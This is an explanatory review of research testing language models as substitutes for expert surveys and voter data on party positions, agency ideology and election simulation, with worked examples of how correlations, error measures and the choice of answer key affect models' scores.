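A simple average treats all experts as equally well informed, but Lindstädt, Proksch and Slapin consider this unlikely (*When Experts Disagree*, 2018). Marquardt and Pemstein add that experts may interpret the same scale differently, which can make the average inaccurate. If nine experts place a party at 8 and a tenth reads the scale backwards and answers 2, the average falls to 7.4.

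Differences between countries in how experts use the scale seem to matter less. De la Cerda and colleagues had every expert place the same invented parties, described in short texts called anchoring vignettes, so that differences in the answers would reveal differences in how experts use the scale. Correcting for these barely changed the placements of real parties on economic policy (the raw and corrected scores correlated at 0.99).

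### Experts, voters, manifestos and GPT-3.5

*Mapping (A)Ideology* (Di Leo, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared left–right scores from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with those from three human sources: expert surveys, voters' placements of parties in national election studies, and the Manifesto Project.

The researchers gave GPT-3.5 only the names and countries of two parties and asked which was more right-wing. They did this for every possible pair of parties at each European election from 1979 to 2019, put each question seven times and kept the commonest answer. To turn these choices into scores, they used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each party *i* a score *λ* such that

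log(odds that the model picks party *i* over party *j*) = *λ*ᵢ − *λ*ⱼ

If one party scores 2 points higher than another, the odds that GPT-3.5 will label it the more right-wing are e², or about 7 to 1.

This table gives correlations for two of the nine elections, from Di Leo, Zeng and colleagues' *Online Appendix for Mapping (A)Ideology*. The voter data don't extend to 2019:

| Sources compared | 2009 | 2019 |
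|---|---|---|
| Experts and voters | 0.79 | – |
| Experts and manifestos | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Voters and manifestos | 0.28 | – |
| GPT-3.5 and experts | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| GPT-3.5 and voters | 0.58 | – |
| GPT-3.5 and manifestos | 0.44 | 0.59 |

Across all nine elections combined, GPT-3.5's scores correlated at 0.77 with the experts' scores, 0.68 with the voters' and 0.49 with the manifesto scores. The experts' scores explained 68.2 per cent of the variation in GPT-3.5's scores within countries and years, and adding the manifesto scores raised this only to 68.7 per cent.

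Part of the disagreement with manifestos comes from errors in the manifesto data. In 2009 the Greek Communist Party's manifesto scored 70.59 on a scale from −100 (left) to 100 (right), which Di Leo and his co-authors think was probably a typing mistake. Removing that party and one other Greek left-wing party raised the correlation between GPT-3.5 and the manifestos in southern Europe from −0.11 to 0.55. The disagreement also depends on the formula used to calculate left–right positions. When the researchers applied a different one to the same manifesto data, GPT-3.5 agreed with the result almost as well as it did with the experts.

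GPT-3.5 also misplaced some parties. Experts placed Finland's Swedish People's Party at 6.8 out of 10, right of centre, and voters agreed, but GPT-3.5 placed it well to the left. It placed Switzerland's small Christian Social Party on the right, although the party's manifesto scored −33.71, which is left of centre. A model that receives only a name may be guessing from the words in it, and "Christian" often appears in the names of conservative parties. A rule that sorts parties by words such as "communist", "green" and "conservative" would be a useful baseline, because it would get many of the pairs right with no other information about the parties.

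The wording of the question also affected the scores. When the researchers asked which party was more left-wing, the new scores correlated with the original ones at 0.78 to 0.92, though the two questions should produce the same order. Giving GPT-3.5 four correct examples first made it worse, and its correlation with the experts in 2009 fell from 0.78 to 0.44. The newer GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B both outperformed GPT-3.5 on the main task, and all three are far behind the best models of late 2026.

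A high correlation doesn't show that a model puts parties in the right place. If a model placed every party 2 points too far to the right, its scores would still correlate perfectly with the experts'. Attia and Chudziak cite a 2025 study in which models' estimates of extreme parties were more moderate than those of human coders. A correlation can also stay high despite this kind of error.

### Parties' own placements

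Ecker and colleagues compared manifestos and expert surveys with the positions that members of parliament reported for themselves, and found that the three differ. Members know their party's internal debates better than outsiders do, but they may want to see their party as more reasonable or more distinctive than it is.

The same is true of individual politicians in the United States, where candidates' questionnaire answers agree only moderately with expert ratings within each party.

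### Position and importance

Researchers can also have models score parties from their manifestos and compare the scores with experts' placements. *Measuring issue salience for political parties using LLMs* (Benoit and Laver, 2026) describes an earlier study that did this, *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding* (Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues, 2026). Three models summarised each manifesto's statements on an issue, then scored the party's position on a seven-point scale. On five of six issues, the average of their scores correlated with expert placements at about 0.90. That is close to the highest correlation one could expect, because two halves of the expert panel don't agree perfectly with each other either.

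Benoit and Laver then had Gemini 2.5 Pro read 246 manifestos from 21 countries and estimate how much importance each party gave the same six issues. Because importance is relative, the method that worked best had the model divide a fixed total among the six, so that giving more weight to one issue meant giving less to the others. To check that Gemini was using only the text, they added a seventh issue that they expected no manifesto to mention, defending the planet from asteroids, and Gemini always scored it zero.

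The correlation with experts averaged only 0.48. It was 0.71 for the environment and 0.70 for immigration, but 0.08 for social policy. One likely reason the social policy correlation was so low is that nearly every manifesto discusses the subject at length. When Gemini could score each issue freely from 0 to 10, social policy averaged 9.4, so the parties' scores could differ little.

Benoit and Laver also report a higher average correlation of 0.63 for the 72 manifestos on which experts had rated all six issues, after rescaling the experts' ratings to a fixed total. But the same six correlations also appear in the paper for a comparison between the experts and the Manifesto Project's human coders. One of the two sets may be a misprint, so 0.48 is the safer figure.

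Gemini and the human coders both found more emphasis on economic and social policy in the manifestos than the experts thought the parties gave these subjects. Benoit and Laver suggest that manifestos routinely cover them at length, and that experts see priorities the text doesn't reveal. Experts may instead rely on what a party is famous for, and so overrate the importance of the environment to the Greens and of immigration to the far right. Comparing expert ratings with manifestos can't show which explanation is right, because both would produce the same gap.

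### Replacing a survey after a shock

In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an initiative of the Trump administration, coordinated mass dismissals across US federal agencies. Researchers wanted to know whether it had targeted agencies with a liberal reputation. The latest expert ratings dated from 2014, and experts surveyed after the dismissals might have let their knowledge of which agencies had lost staff influence their answers.

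*Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (Wu, 2025) used three models released before the layoffs began. For each of the 7,503 possible pairs of 123 agencies, Wu asked each model three times which agency was "perceived to be more liberal", then turned the answers into scores with the Bradley–Terry method.

Wu checked the scores against the 2014 survey, which more than 1,500 federal executives answered. The correlations were 0.90 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.82 for Microsoft's Phi-4 and 0.80 for Mistral Small 3. With all three models, agencies that scored as more liberal were significantly more likely to have had layoffs, even after Wu controlled for their budgets and staff numbers. An earlier analysis based on the 2014 ratings had found the same.

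Wu then measured how far people see each agency as a producer or supporter of knowledge, which no survey had covered. The idea came from far-right writers who want to dismantle universities, the media and the civil service. The National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health scored among the highest. This score also predicted layoffs, even after Wu controlled for ideology.

The ideology scores have reasonable support, but Wu acknowledges that the knowledge scores have no benchmark. Wu also warns that a researcher who keeps adjusting a prompt could end up with a meaningless score that happens to predict the outcome. Wu therefore proposes using models this way only if there is a strong theory that the quantity matters and researchers could have surveyed experts before the event but can't now.

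The models also agreed with each other more than their agreement with the survey can explain. If Mistral and Phi-4 resembled each other only because both reproduced the survey's ratings, their scores would correlate at about 0.66, the product of their correlations with the survey (0.80 and 0.82), but they correlated at 0.92. Some of the excess may reflect noise in the survey or real changes since 2014, but some probably comes from mistakes the models share because they learned from similar text. Agreement among several models is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

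### Shared reputation or independent knowledge

Models have learned from the material that experts consult and from what the experts have written. Rovny and colleagues note that researchers still use the Chapel Hill scores as the standard benchmark for models' placements. If a party has changed but its reputation hasn't, the experts and the model could agree closely and both be wrong.

Di Leo and colleagues accept much of this. They conclude that GPT-3.5's scores reflect "the reputational, rather than policy-based, aspect of party positioning", and that models and experts may have similar biases. They also searched ten years of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages often used for training, and found no usable copies of the original survey data, so GPT-3.5 is less likely to have memorised the scores. But it could have learned the same reputations from encyclopedia articles that describe a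 party as centre-right.

Defenders of expert surveys can reply that a single record is often misleading, and that averaging many informed judgements cancels out the errors. The Greek Communist manifesto is an example of a misleading record, because nobody who knew the party would have placed it on the right. An expert can also recognise when a Dutch governing party rejected an opposition motion for tactical reasons.

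Averaging works only on errors that differ from one expert to the next. Thomson Reuters' *The Widom of Crowds and Reliability of Surveys* (2026) illustrates this with Francis Galton's contest in which fairgoers guessed the weight of an ox. If they had compared guesses first, the guesses might have clustered tightly around the wrong weight. Let *σ* be the typical error of one expert, *n* the number of experts and *r* the correlation between their errors. The typical error of the average is then

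*σ* × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

With 20 experts and a typical error of 1.5 points each, the average is off by about 0.34 points if the errors are independent. If the errors correlate at 0.3, the average is off by about 0.87 points, and adding experts can't bring that below 0.82. In that case, a tester who estimated the error from the experts' disagreement would get only about 0.28 points, because a mistake they all make doesn't spread their answers out.

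Parties that suddenly change position can help show whether a model knows where a party stands now or is repeating its reputation. Di Leo and colleagues tested whether changes in GPT-3.5's scores from one election to the next matched changes in the human sources, and most of the correlations were indistinguishable from zero. We would expect this from a model that repeats long-standing reputations, but changes in the manifesto and voter scores also mostly failed to match changes in the expert scores. Most parties move little between elections, so much of the measured change may be noise.

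A better test would use a few sharp reversals in parties' positions that researchers had identified in advance from votes or official decisions. The war in Ukraine may provide some, and Bakker, Hooghe and colleagues ran a special wave of the Chapel Hill survey about it in 2023. If the experts' placements moved with the parties' votes while a model given only party names kept giving the old positions, the experts would have shown knowledge that the model lacked. If neither moved, both were probably relying on the parties' reputations.

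Models can also be tested against outcomes that neither they nor the experts had seen. In a manuscript of the study of party positions, Benoit et al. (2025) had models score the policy declarations of coalition governments. These scores fitted standard theories of government formation better than human coders' scores did. This is some evidence of accuracy independent of expert opinion, though it assumes that the theories are right. The DOGE layoffs are a less useful test, because officials may have chosen agencies by their reputation for being liberal. A measure of reputation would then predict the layoffs whether or not the agencies' policies were really liberal.

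New parties would make another good test, especially those that don't fit a familiar label. Germany's Bündnis Sahra Wagenknecht split from the Left party and combines far-left origins with cultural positions that Rovny and colleagues describe as far right. A researcher could take a model trained before the party existed, remove the party's name from its manifesto, and have the model place the party on economic and cultural policy. The model couldn't draw on the party's reputation, so a close match with the experts would be evidence that both had identified the party's stated positions. The researcher would still need votes in parliament to check whether the party acts on them.

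## Simulated Czech voters, election results and survey answers

For voters, unlike politicians, the only references are election totals and survey answers. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues, 2026) used both to test a simulation of the 2021 Czech parliamentary election.

### From profiles to vote shares

The researchers based the simulated voters on a survey of 3,880 people, designed to be representative of Czech adults. For each person, they wrote a short profile in Czech with ten details: gender, age, education, region, district, size of municipality, employment, household income, self-rated living standard and interest in politics. One profile describes a 43-year-old man who works full-time, lives in a small municipality in the Beroun district and has little interest in politics. It ends with an unfinished sentence about which party he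 voted for.

Four OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 completed the profiles. For each person, the model gave the probability that he or she had voted, and the probability of each party if so. Suppose it gives the man from Beroun an 80 per cent chance of having voted and, if he did, a 50 per cent chance of having chosen ANO, then the governing party. He adds 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 of a vote to ANO, and his other 0.4 goes to its rivals. Adding up all the profiles gives

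party's share = sum of P(voted) × P(party if voted) / sum of P(voted)

Neruda and colleagues call this soft voting. It keeps the model's uncertainty in the total. If a model gave every voter a 55 per cent chance of choosing ANO, soft voting would give the party 55 per cent of the votes, whereas counting only each voter's most likely choice would give it all of them.

They scored the resulting shares by mean absolute error, the average distance between the simulated share and the reference, ignoring whether the simulation was too high or too low. Here is an invented election with three parties:

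| Party | Official result | Survey respondents' claims | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 50% | 45% | 46% |
| Blue | 30% | 35% | 33% |
| Yellow | 20% | 20% | 21% |

The simulation differs from the official result by 4, 3 and 1 points, a mean absolute error of 8/3, or about 2.7 points. It differs from the respondents' claims by 1, 2 and 1 points, a mean absolute error of about 1.3. For the simulation to match the official result exactly, 4% of the simulated votes would have to move to another party, which is half the total error of 8 points.

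Small parties can make this average look better. If the election also had three tiny parties whose results the simulation predicted almost exactly, the error against the official result would fall by about half, even though the simulation would be no better on the three main parties.

### Results with and without profiles

The best models had a mean absolute error of about 2.5 percentage points against the official results, which Neruda and colleagues compare to that of high-quality pre-election polls. The models divided the vote among nine categories (eight parties or coalitions and "other"). If the average covers all nine, the errors add up to about 22.5 points, and about 11 per cent of the votes would have to move between categories to match the official results.

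The researchers also compared the simulations with the votes that survey respondents said they had cast, both nationally and in the country's 14 regions. They show these errors in charts but give no overall figure in the text. In another chart, they score the respondents' reported votes, the models and three polling agencies against the official results. Scoring the reported votes is useful because a model that reproduced them perfectly would also reproduce any errors in them.

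The comparison with polls favors the models, because the agencies polled voters before the election, while the models' training data ran to October 2023 or June 2024 and so probably included the results. To see how much the models had learned about the result, Neruda and colleagues tried two prompts without profiles. The "citizen" prompt described the voter only as a resident of the country, and the "direct" prompt asked for the turnout and result. They ran each prompt ten times and averaged the answers.

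When asked directly, GPT-4.1 had an error of only 0.5 points, compared with about 2.5 points in the best simulations. Neruda and colleagues conclude that it had effectively retrieved the result from its training data. They also report that adding profiles did not always improve on the two baselines at the national level. An error of 2.5 points is therefore poor evidence that a model can work out an election result from voters' characteristics. The Czech election of October 2025 would be a better test of these four models because it took place after their training data ended.

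Neruda and colleagues think the profiles are mainly valuable for the patterns they produce. Across profiles, GPT-4o's simulated support for two centre-right and liberal coalitions, SPOLU and PirSTAN, rose and fell together (a correlation of 0.76), while support for ANO and PirSTAN moved in opposite directions (−0.81). These patterns resemble how voters really moved between parties during the campaign. But commentary on Czech politics describes the same two blocs, so the models may also have learned them from that. The researchers call elections an unusually easy case because so much has been written about who votes for whom.

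### Why claimed votes and official results differ

Official results include only people who voted, while a survey of adults also reaches people who stayed at home, some of whom may claim to have voted. Intentions are a still less reliable guide. PAQ Research (2023) followed Czech voters through the 2021 campaign and estimated that about 200,000 people who had declared for SPD in April did not vote in October. (This SPD is a Czech far-right party, unrelated to Germany's Social Democrats.)

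A simulation can also get turnout badly wrong without the error affecting its vote shares. If a model halved everyone's probability of voting, every party's share would stay the same. GPT-4.1-nano gave 61 per cent of the respondents no chance of having voted, so its simulated election depended on fewer than 1,500 of the 3,880 profiles.

Respondents who did vote may misremember their choice, especially if they have since changed their minds, or may prefer not to admit it. Sampling adds more error. In a random sample of 3,880 voters, the estimate for a party with 25 per cent support would fall within about 1.4 points of its true share 19 times out of 20. Real samples are less accurate because some respondents didn't vote and people who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse.

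Pollsters try to correct for such differences. The Czech polling company STEM sets quotas for combinations of gender, age and education, then weights its respondents by factors including how they voted in 2021. This is sensible for measuring current opinion, but using the weighted survey as an independent record of the 2021 vote would be circular, because the weights bring its totals into line with the official results.

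Official results are also available only by place, so they can show how the Beroun district voted but not how its men voted, let alone one 43-year-old man.

### Correct totals and wrong subgroups

Suppose 50 men and 50 women vote, and 20 of the men and 30 of the women choose Red. A simulation in which 10 men and 40 women choose Red gets the total of 50 votes right, but it understates Red's share among men by 20 percentage points and overstates it among women by the same amount.

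Something similar happened when Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, simulated American voters in three presidential elections. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the race, gender, age, education, ideology and political interest of real survey respondents, and compared its predictions with the votes these people reported. They included only those who had reported voting for one of the two main candidates:

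| Election | Individual votes correct | Error in the total | Democratic share among men | Democratic share among women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 82.2% | 2.6 points | 8.5 too low | 3.3 too high |
| 2016 | 83.2% | 0.1 points | 9.4 too low | 8.6 too high |
| 2020 | 84.7% | 3.1 points | 10.6 too low | 3.5 too high |

In 2016 the total was almost exactly right because the errors for men and women cancelled out. Misreported votes are unlikely to explain these errors, because men would have had to overstate their support for the Democrats by about 9 points while women overstated theirs for the Republicans by almost as much.

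Asking Claude about each voter five times didn't help either, because it gave the same answer every time for more than 99 per cent of voters. Claude consistently put too much weight on gender. When the prompt stated only a voter's gender, Claude assigned all the men to one candidate and all the women to the other.

Leaving gender out of the full profile reduced the larger of the two gender errors in 2020 from 10.7 to 6.2 points, with almost no loss of individual accuracy. But leaving out race made the simulated Democratic share among Black voters 18.5 points lower than the reported share, compared with a gap of less than 1 point when race was included. Adding an instruction not to under-represent the voter's racial or ethnic community increased the error for some groups. For Native Americans, it rose from 12.4 to 25.8 points, though the sample included only 89 of them.

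Even correct subgroup totals don't show that a model represents individuals. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that randomly shuffling the simulated answers among the people would leave the overall totals unchanged. Shuffling them within a subgroup would likewise leave that subgroup's totals unchanged.

European studies suggest that much of the accuracy of simulated totals comes from knowing the country. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) compared simulated answers with the European Social Survey and found that they matched national averages mainly because the prompt named the country. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), a specially trained system predicted the distribution of answers to questions it had not been trained on. On average,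 about 4.5 per cent of the simulated answers would have had to change to match the real distribution. Using the plain national figure instead gave 5.6 per cent, so the profiles removed only about a fifth of the error.

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation that has run its own experiments with simulated respondents, summarises the wider research similarly. It says that AI estimates tend to stereotype groups and understate disagreement, and that they represent Republicans' views less well than Democrats'.

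### Why a survey answer is not a roll-call vote

Surveys can also ask people how they would vote on a bill that Congress has considered. Hill and Huber (2019), in *On the Meaning of Survey Reports of Roll-Call “Votes”*, argue that these answers are not equivalent to legislators' roll-call votes, even though respondents and legislators face the same choice. A legislator has staff to study the bill, knows where the parties stand and may lose her seat over her vote, whereas a respondent may be hearing of the bill for the first time and has nothing at stake. Hill and Huber cite earlier research in which people gave opinions on bills that didn't exist.

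Three experiments had more than 9,000 respondents in total. Some respondents saw only a bill's title and a short description, as in an ordinary survey. Others also learned how the parties had voted on it in Congress. For a trade agreement with South Korea, for example, they learned that 91 per cent of Republicans and 31 per cent of Democrats had voted in favour.

In the first experiment, on eight bills in 2014, support among Democratic and Republican respondents differed by an average of 26 points without this information and 41 points with it. The gap between the parties in the House was 56 points. In the second, on 12 Senate votes, the information widened the gap among respondents from 28 to 40 points, compared with 62 in the Senate.

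These people may simply have been following their party, and their first answers may have been closer to their real views. The third experiment helps to test this because it also gave some respondents information that didn't mention the parties. Telling them the overall vote in the chamber clearly changed support on 5 of 11 bills. For five bills, other respondents read a summary of the official budget analysis, which in most cases stated how much the bill would add to the deficit. Their average support fell by about eight points, although the effect was statistically clear on only two of the five.

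Hill and Huber also found larger party effects on subjects where respondents felt less able to judge policy, as expected if people use the parties' votes to make up for what they don't know, but the result was too uncertain to distinguish from chance. The experiments show that answers depend on what respondents know about a bill, but not which answer is sincere or how a respondent would vote after months in Congress.

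Unlike an uninformed respondent, a model has probably been trained on text that reports how the parties voted on well-known bills. If it answered as the informed respondents did in the first experiment, it would show a gap of 41 points. If it were then scored against an ordinary survey with a gap of 26 points, it would seem to exaggerate the division between the parties by 15 points.

Referendums are more like roll calls because citizens' votes decide the outcome. Hill and Huber caution that many people abstain, rely on party cues or vote no when they don't understand a proposal. Like elections, referendums produce only vote totals.

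### How often people repeat their own answers

People sometimes answer the same survey question differently when asked again, so a model can't reasonably be expected to match every answer. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, accounted for this by asking 1,052 Americans the same questions twice, two weeks apart. An AI interviewer had also interviewed each participant for two hours. The researchers put each transcript into a model's prompt and had the model answer as that person 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey.

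The simulated answers matched the participants' first answers 68.85 per cent of the time. The participants matched themselves 81.25 per cent of the time. Park and colleagues divided one figure by the other:

normalised accuracy = 68.85 / 81.25 = 0.85

This is the source of the claim that the agents were 85 per cent as accurate as the participants. The claim doesn't mean that the agents got 85 per cent of the answers right. Agents that received only demographic details, including political ideology, scored 0.71.

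A model can exceed this retest score, although researchers often treat it as a ceiling. Suppose someone's answer to a yes-or-no question varies at random, and she says yes nine times out of ten. Two of her answers will agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of the time. A model that always predicts yes will be right 90 per cent of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 1.10. A perfectly consistent answer can also be false, as when someone falsely claims to have voted and repeats the claim two weeks later.

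Normalised accuracy should also be compared with a baseline. If 72 per cent of people answer yes to a question and their retest consistency is 82 per cent, predicting yes for everyone gives a normalised accuracy of 0.88 without distinguishing between any two people.

A 2026 revision of the study used the much newer Claude Opus 5.5 and removed 27 questions that resembled the interview questions. Simulations based on the interviews were 69.4 per cent accurate, and adding the participants' other survey answers raised accuracy by about three points. For 200 participants, the revision also compared the simulations with a generic one that had no information about the person. Simulations based on demographics agreed with the generic simulation 75 per cent of the time but with the real person only 61 per cent. Those based on interviews and survey answers agreed with the real person 73 per cent of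 the time and with the generic simulation 64 per cent.

Richer information also made the simulated people's attitudes less predictable from their ideology, though still more predictable than those of real people. The average correlation between attitudes and political ideology was 0.57 in the simulations based on demographics, 0.38 in those based on interviews and survey answers, and 0.26 among the participants themselves. Three of the researchers have since co-founded a company that develops such simulations, but the revision reports the remaining distortions in detail.

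High normalised accuracy may still be of little use for predicting how individuals differ. The Twin-2K project collected more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 Americans, and its simulations predicted held-out answers with 71.7 per cent accuracy, about 88 per cent of the retest benchmark. Wang and colleagues used these simulations to reconstruct 12 behavioural studies. The simulations could reproduce average effects but gave little information about which people would differ from the average. Newer models and more detailed profiles improved some results but didn't reliably reduce the number of real people a researcher would need to survey.

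## How much a change of reference can move a model's score

A tester with both a politician's questionnaire answers and her voting record can score a model against either. On yes-or-no questions, the two scores can differ by at most the share of questions on which her answers and votes disagree.

Suppose a test has 100 items about Ines Vogt, and her questionnaire answers differ from her votes on 15 of them. The model answers each item once. On the 85 items where the two records agree, it gets the same score whichever record is used as the reference. On each of the other 15, its answer must match one record and miss the other. If it matches her questionnaire answer on 10 and her vote on 5, it scores five points higher against the questionnaire, regardless of its score on the 85.

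In general, let *d* be the share of discordant items, *q* the share of those on which the model sides with the stated position, and *a* its accuracy where the records agree. Then

score against stated positions = (1 − *d*)*a* + *dq*

score against votes = (1 − *d*)*a* + *d*(1 − *q*)

and subtracting the second from the first gives

difference = *d*(2*q* − 1)

The model's accuracy on the other items does not affect the difference. The difference is largest when the model matches the same record whenever the two differ (*q* = 1 or *q* = 0), so it cannot exceed *d*.

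If *q* is one half, the two scores are equal even when the records differ on half the test. Equal scores are therefore no evidence that the two records are interchangeable. A tester can also calculate *q* from the scores, because *q* = ½ + difference/(2*d*). If a model scores 80 per cent against answers and 74 per cent against votes, and *d* is 15 per cent, it must have matched the answers on 70 per cent of the items where the records differ.

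### The limits for real politicians

The congruence rates for Swiss, Dutch and American politicians supply real values of *d*:

| Politicians | Discordant share (*d*) | Difference if *q* = 0.75 | Score against votes for a perfect copy of stated positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss MPs | 13.7% | 6.9 points | 86.3% |
| Dutch opposition parties | 18.4% | 9.2 points | 81.6% |
| US Congress, environmental votes | 27% | 13.5 points | 73% |
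| Dutch parties overall | 27.8% | 13.9 points | 72.2% |
| Dutch governing parties | 49.0% | 24.5 points | 51.0% |

The last column equals the congruence rate because a model that reproduced every stated position would have *a* = 1 and *q* = 1, and so would score 1 − *d* against votes. For the Dutch governing parties, such a model would score 51 per cent, and a tester who had only the votes might conclude that it was guessing.

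These limits apply only to questions that parliament later voted on. They may also be somewhat too high, because some discordant pairs come from a loose match between a question and a bill.

If a test allows a third answer, such as "neutral", a model's answer may match neither record. The difference between its two scores is then *d* × (*s* − *v*), where *s* is the share of discordant items on which it matches the stated position and *v* is the share on which it matches the vote. This still can't exceed *d*. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) gives a non-political example with several possible answers. Two sets of labels differed on 37 of 1,065 items, or 3.5 per cent. A small model called Laya scored 86.9 per cent against the first set, and 88.0 per cent if a match with either set counted as correct. These figures imply that it matched the first set on about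 22 of those 37 items and the second on about 12, so scoring it against the second set instead would lower its score by only about one point. Nearly nine in ten of its mistakes were on items where the labels agreed.

The value of *q* for simulated politicians is unclear. Kreutner and colleagues scored their simulation only against votes, and Dalerci and colleagues scored models only against parties' answers. Skill at predicting one may not carry over to the other. In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models on 20 datasets of human responses and found that accuracy varied substantially with the kind of task. But most of the decisions in their data were what people said they would do in hypothetical situations, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well models predict real votes.

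### Two models that change places

A change of reference can also reverse the order of two models. Suppose one model copies each Swiss MP's questionnaire answers and another copies her party's line. Schwarz and colleagues found that MPs whose answer contradicted the party line voted with the party about two-thirds of the time. Two further figures are assumptions for illustration: answers contradict the party line on 20 per cent of items, and MPs switch on 2 per cent of the rest. In 1,000 items, the models would then predict votes as follows:

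| Answer and vote | Items | Copying answers | Copying the party line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer contradicts the party, MP votes with the party | 133 | Wrong | Right |
| Answer contradicts the party, MP keeps to her answer | 67 | Right | Wrong |
| Answer matches the party, MP keeps to it | 784 | Right | Right |
| Answer matches the party, MP switches | 16 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Total right | 1,000 | 851 | 917 |

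Against the questionnaire, the first model scores 100 per cent and the second 80. Against the votes, the first scores about 85 per cent and the second about 92. A developer's choice between them would depend on which reference was used.

The gap between the models moves by almost 27 points, from 20 in favour of the first to nearly 7 in favour of the second, although only 14.9 per cent of the items are discordant. This is possible because one score falls while the other rises. If the two models side with the stated position on shares *q*₁ and *q*₂ of the discordant items, the change in the gap is

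2*d*(*q*₁ − *q*₂)

so the limit for a comparison is 2*d*. Only a lead larger than that is certain to survive a change of key. For Swiss MPs, that means a lead of more than 27 points. For Dutch governing parties it means more than 98, so almost no lead is safe.

The reversal doesn't depend on the two assumed figures. The models give different answers only where an MP's answer contradicts her party's line, so copying the party predicts votes better whenever such MPs vote with the party more than half the time. Copying the party also predicts votes better at the rates estimated earlier from the Swiss regression.

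### What happened when researchers exchanged references

Researchers in other fields have measured this effect by keeping the answers fixed and changing the answer key. *Same Output, Different Gold* (Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji, 2026) used a benchmark for finding personal information, such as names and phone numbers, in texts in six languages. Two people had independently labelled nearly every text. The researchers treated each person's labels as a system's output and scored them against both the benchmark's official key and an expert's new labels.

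The first annotator had an F1 score of 91.6 against the official key and 86.7 against the expert's labels, while the second had scores of 88.8 and 86.8. The first annotator's lead of 2.8 points therefore disappeared when the reference changed. In Hindi, a lead of 4.0 points became a deficit of 1.3, though that deficit was too small to distinguish from zero.

The cause was an undocumented default in the software. When the annotators disagreed and nobody adjudicated, it kept the first annotator's version 98.7 per cent of the time, so the official key partly copied one of the outputs it was used to score. A political answer key could have the same flaw if a language model extracted the positions from speeches, because the key might then favour similar models. Kulshreshtha and his co-authors scored people, not models, so the size of the effect may be different for models.

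Medical imaging offers a closer parallel to the difference between words and votes, because its two references record different things. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) had radiologists label 650 chest X-rays from the images alone, and separately label the written reports on the same patients. The two people who read the reports agreed closely, with a score of 0.94 for consolidation (a filling of the lung's airspaces), where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the agreement score between the report labels and the image labels was only about 0.22. One likely reason is that doctors writing reports often know the patient's history, which the image doesn't show.

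The choice of labels also changed which models came out best. For fluid around the lungs, the model rankings under the two sets of labels were almost identical, with a correlation of about 0.96, but for partial lung collapse they were nearly unrelated (about 0.21) within a group that included several of the strongest models.

Many such comparisons are inconclusive. *CHARTER* (2026), an audit of methods in computational pathology, changed the reference in 15 comparisons between two candidates. The order reversed in four, stayed the same in two, and was too uncertain to establish in the other nine.

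### Random errors in a reference

References can also disagree because one of them contains random errors, such as coders' slips. When a test places parties on a scale, these errors lower the correlation between the model's placements and the reference. Reliability here means the share of a measure's variation that isn't random error, from 0 to 1. If *r* is the correlation that error-free measures would show, then

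observed correlation = *r* × √(reliability of the model's placements × reliability of the reference)

Suppose *r* is 0.90 and the model's placements have a reliability of 0.95. If the reference has a reliability of 0.60, the observed correlation is 0.90 × √(0.95 × 0.60), or about 0.68. If the reference has a reliability of 0.90, the same placements give a correlation of about 0.83.

Di Leo and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's party placements correlated at 0.77 with experts' placements and 0.49 with manifesto scores. According to the formula, if experts and manifestos measured the same thing, random error could explain the whole difference only if the manifesto scores were about 40 per cent as reliable as the experts' placements, since (0.49/0.77)² is about 0.40. If the manifesto scores are more reliable than that, part of the difference must have another cause, such as manifestos measuring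 something else or GPT-3.5 sharing the experts' errors.

The formula fails when the model and the reference share errors, because it assumes that their errors are unrelated. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) deals with this problem in medical diagnosis by calculating a best and a worst case. The same approach works for a yes-or-no political test. If a model's true accuracy is 90 per cent and the reference is also wrong on 10 per cent of items, the model scores 100 per cent when both are wrong on the same items and 80 per cent when their errors never overlap.

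Random errors in a yes-or-no answer key pull every score towards 50 per cent. If 5 per cent of the entries are wrong, models with true accuracies of 90 and 80 per cent will score 86 and 77 on average. The better model stays ahead on average, although chance can reverse the order in a small test. Switching the key from questionnaire answers to votes can reverse the order however large the test, because when dissenting MPs vote differently from their answers, they tend to move towards their party's position.

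Removing uncertain items would reduce noise. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) found that weaker models appeared better than stronger ones on medical findings when the correct label was uncertain, while the stronger models were ahead when it was certain, though some of the differences may have been due to chance. For politicians, however, removing every item on which the records conflict would remove the cases that show whether a model follows their words or their votes.

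### A test that uses both references

A test of simulated politicians should therefore keep the items on which a politician's stated position and vote conflict, and report them separately. The tester first collects items for which each politician has both a stated position and a recorded vote. The model then answers one question about each item, such as "Does Ines Vogt support a fuel tax?", and the tester marks the answer against both records.

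The formula for the difference applies only when the same answer is marked against both keys. If the tester instead asks separately what Vogt told voters and how she voted, a well-informed model can score 100 per cent on each key. Asking these two questions alongside the general one would show whether a model that gets that one "wrong" lacks the fact or interprets "support" differently.

Both scores need a baseline from the party line. Here is how the results might look for an invented model tested on the 1,000 items from the earlier example, 149 of them discordant. It is right on 90 per cent of the items where the records agree:

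| Result | Model | Copying the party line |
|---|---|---|
| Score against questionnaire answers | 87.0% | 80.0% |
| Score against votes | 81.1% | 91.7% |
| Discordant items on which it sides with the answer | 70% | 11% |

The model scores higher than the party rule on answers, so it must contain information about individual MPs. But copying the party predicts votes better than the model does. A reader could not learn either fact from a single score of 87 or 81 per cent.

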